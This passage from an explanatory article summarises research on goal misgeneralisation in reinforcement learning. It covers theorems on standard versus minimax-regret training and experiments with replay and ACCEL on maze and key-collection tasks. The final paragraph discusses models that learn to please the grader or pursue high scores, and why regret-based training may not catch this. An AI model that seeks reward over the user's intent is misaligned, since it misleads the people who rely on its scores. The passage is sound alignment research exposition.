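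Their first theorem concerns standard training, which maximises the average return. Real training rarely finds the exact maximum, so they assume only that it finds some policy within $\varepsilon$ of it. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one such policy pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls short on the intended goal by more than $\beta C$. It stays within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum because ignoring the intended goal lowers the return by at most 1 in each distinguishing level, and therefore by at most $\alpha$ on average. With $\alpha = \varepsilon = 0.01$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $C = 0.5$, a policy within 0.01 of the maximum in training can fall short by more than 0.45 in deployment. If training contains no distinguishing levels, even an exactly optimal policy can pursue the proxy.

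The theorem establishes that standard training could end with such a policy, but not how likely that is. It leaves the forecaster's question open.

The second theorem concerns training that minimises the worst-case regret,

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G(\pi; \Lambda)$$

where $G$ is the shortfall of policy $\pi$ from the best achievable return and an adversary chooses the mix of levels $\Lambda$. If an agent ignores cheese that is away from the corner, the adversary can serve more levels of that kind until the agent learns to go to it. A policy that can see which level it is in could in principle do the best thing in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore loses at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of the available levels, including the one in deployment. Nobody has to name the proxy or predict whether training would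 favour it.

In practice, the adversary has to find the distinguishing levels and estimate regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods. One stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and replays them. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels. They estimated regret either from the best return the agent had achieved in a level or from the true maximum return, which they computed with a graph algorithm.

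When the proxy was the corner of the maze, every version learned to go to the cheese if 1% of the underlying training levels distinguished the cheese from the corner, while standard training needed about 10%. With the true maximum, ACCEL was robust in all three environments at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

The results were worse when the agent had to estimate the maximum return in a more complex task, where agents collect keys to open chests. Keys are scarce in most training levels, so an agent can learn to value keys for their own sake and waste time collecting more than it needs when they are plentiful. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse here than standard training. Agents seldom achieved a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated the maximum there and chose the wrong levels.

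When training contained no distinguishing levels, replay could not find any. ACCEL could still prevent the failure, but only if its edits could create them. A diverse set might help identify what to edit, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't try this.

Their guarantee also assumes that the reward is correct in levels where the proxy and the intended goal differ, which is reasonable for cheese in a maze. The assumption fails when the proxy is pleasing the grader, because the grader supplies the reward. A model that pursues high scores would have low measured regret even where the grader is wrong, so regret would not lead the adversary to choose those situations. More varied tasks might not help either, since the toy model in *Physics of RL* predicts that variety favours reward-seeking. People would first have to find situations where the grader's scores differ from what the user wants,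 and correct the scores there.
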